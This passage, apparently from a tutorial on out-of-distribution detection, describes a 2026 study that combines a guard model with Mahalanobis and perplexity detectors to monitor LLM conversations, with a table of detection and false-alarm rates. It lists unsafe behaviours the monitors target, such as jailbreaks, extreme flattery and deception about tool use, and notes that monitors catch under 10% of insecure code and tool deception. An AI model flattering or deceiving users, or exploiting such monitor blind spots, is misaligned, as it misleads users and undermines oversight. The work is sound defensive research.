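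A system can combine the responses by using two thresholds. For example, it can send moderately suspicious inputs for review and use the cautious default only for the most extreme ones. Setting the stricter threshold requires far more held-out data, because with 1,000 in-distribution inputs, a threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate depends on the score of a single input.

### Add a detector to a guard model

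A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a conversation with a language model is safe. Like an image classifier, it can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combined a guard model with OOD detectors and tested the combination on seven kinds of unsafe conversation excluded from the guard model's training data. These included jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), extreme flattery, insecure code and deception about the use of software tools.

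The monitor has four parts:

1. The guard model is a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on about 85,000 conversations with safe or unsafe labels. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B.
2. A Mahalanobis detector fits one Gaussian to the guard model's last-hidden-layer activations on safe training conversations and measures the distance of a new conversation from it.
3. A perplexity detector uses a second language model, fine-tuned on the safe conversations, to measure how surprising the words of a new conversation are on average.
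4. The combined score is $S_{guard} + \lambda S_{OOD}$. With both detectors, $S_{OOD}$ is the average of their normalized scores. The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that does not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so choosing it requires no OOD data.

The threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

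| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught, average of seven kinds | Jailbreaks caught | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest score from five guard models | 37.1% | 48.4% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Guard model and both detectors | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

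The five guard models did not help because their outputs were highly correlated. All five monitors caught fewer than 10% of the conversations with insecure code or deception about tools. In a separate test with the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the detector still caught an average of 44.8% of unsafe conversations, the same as before.
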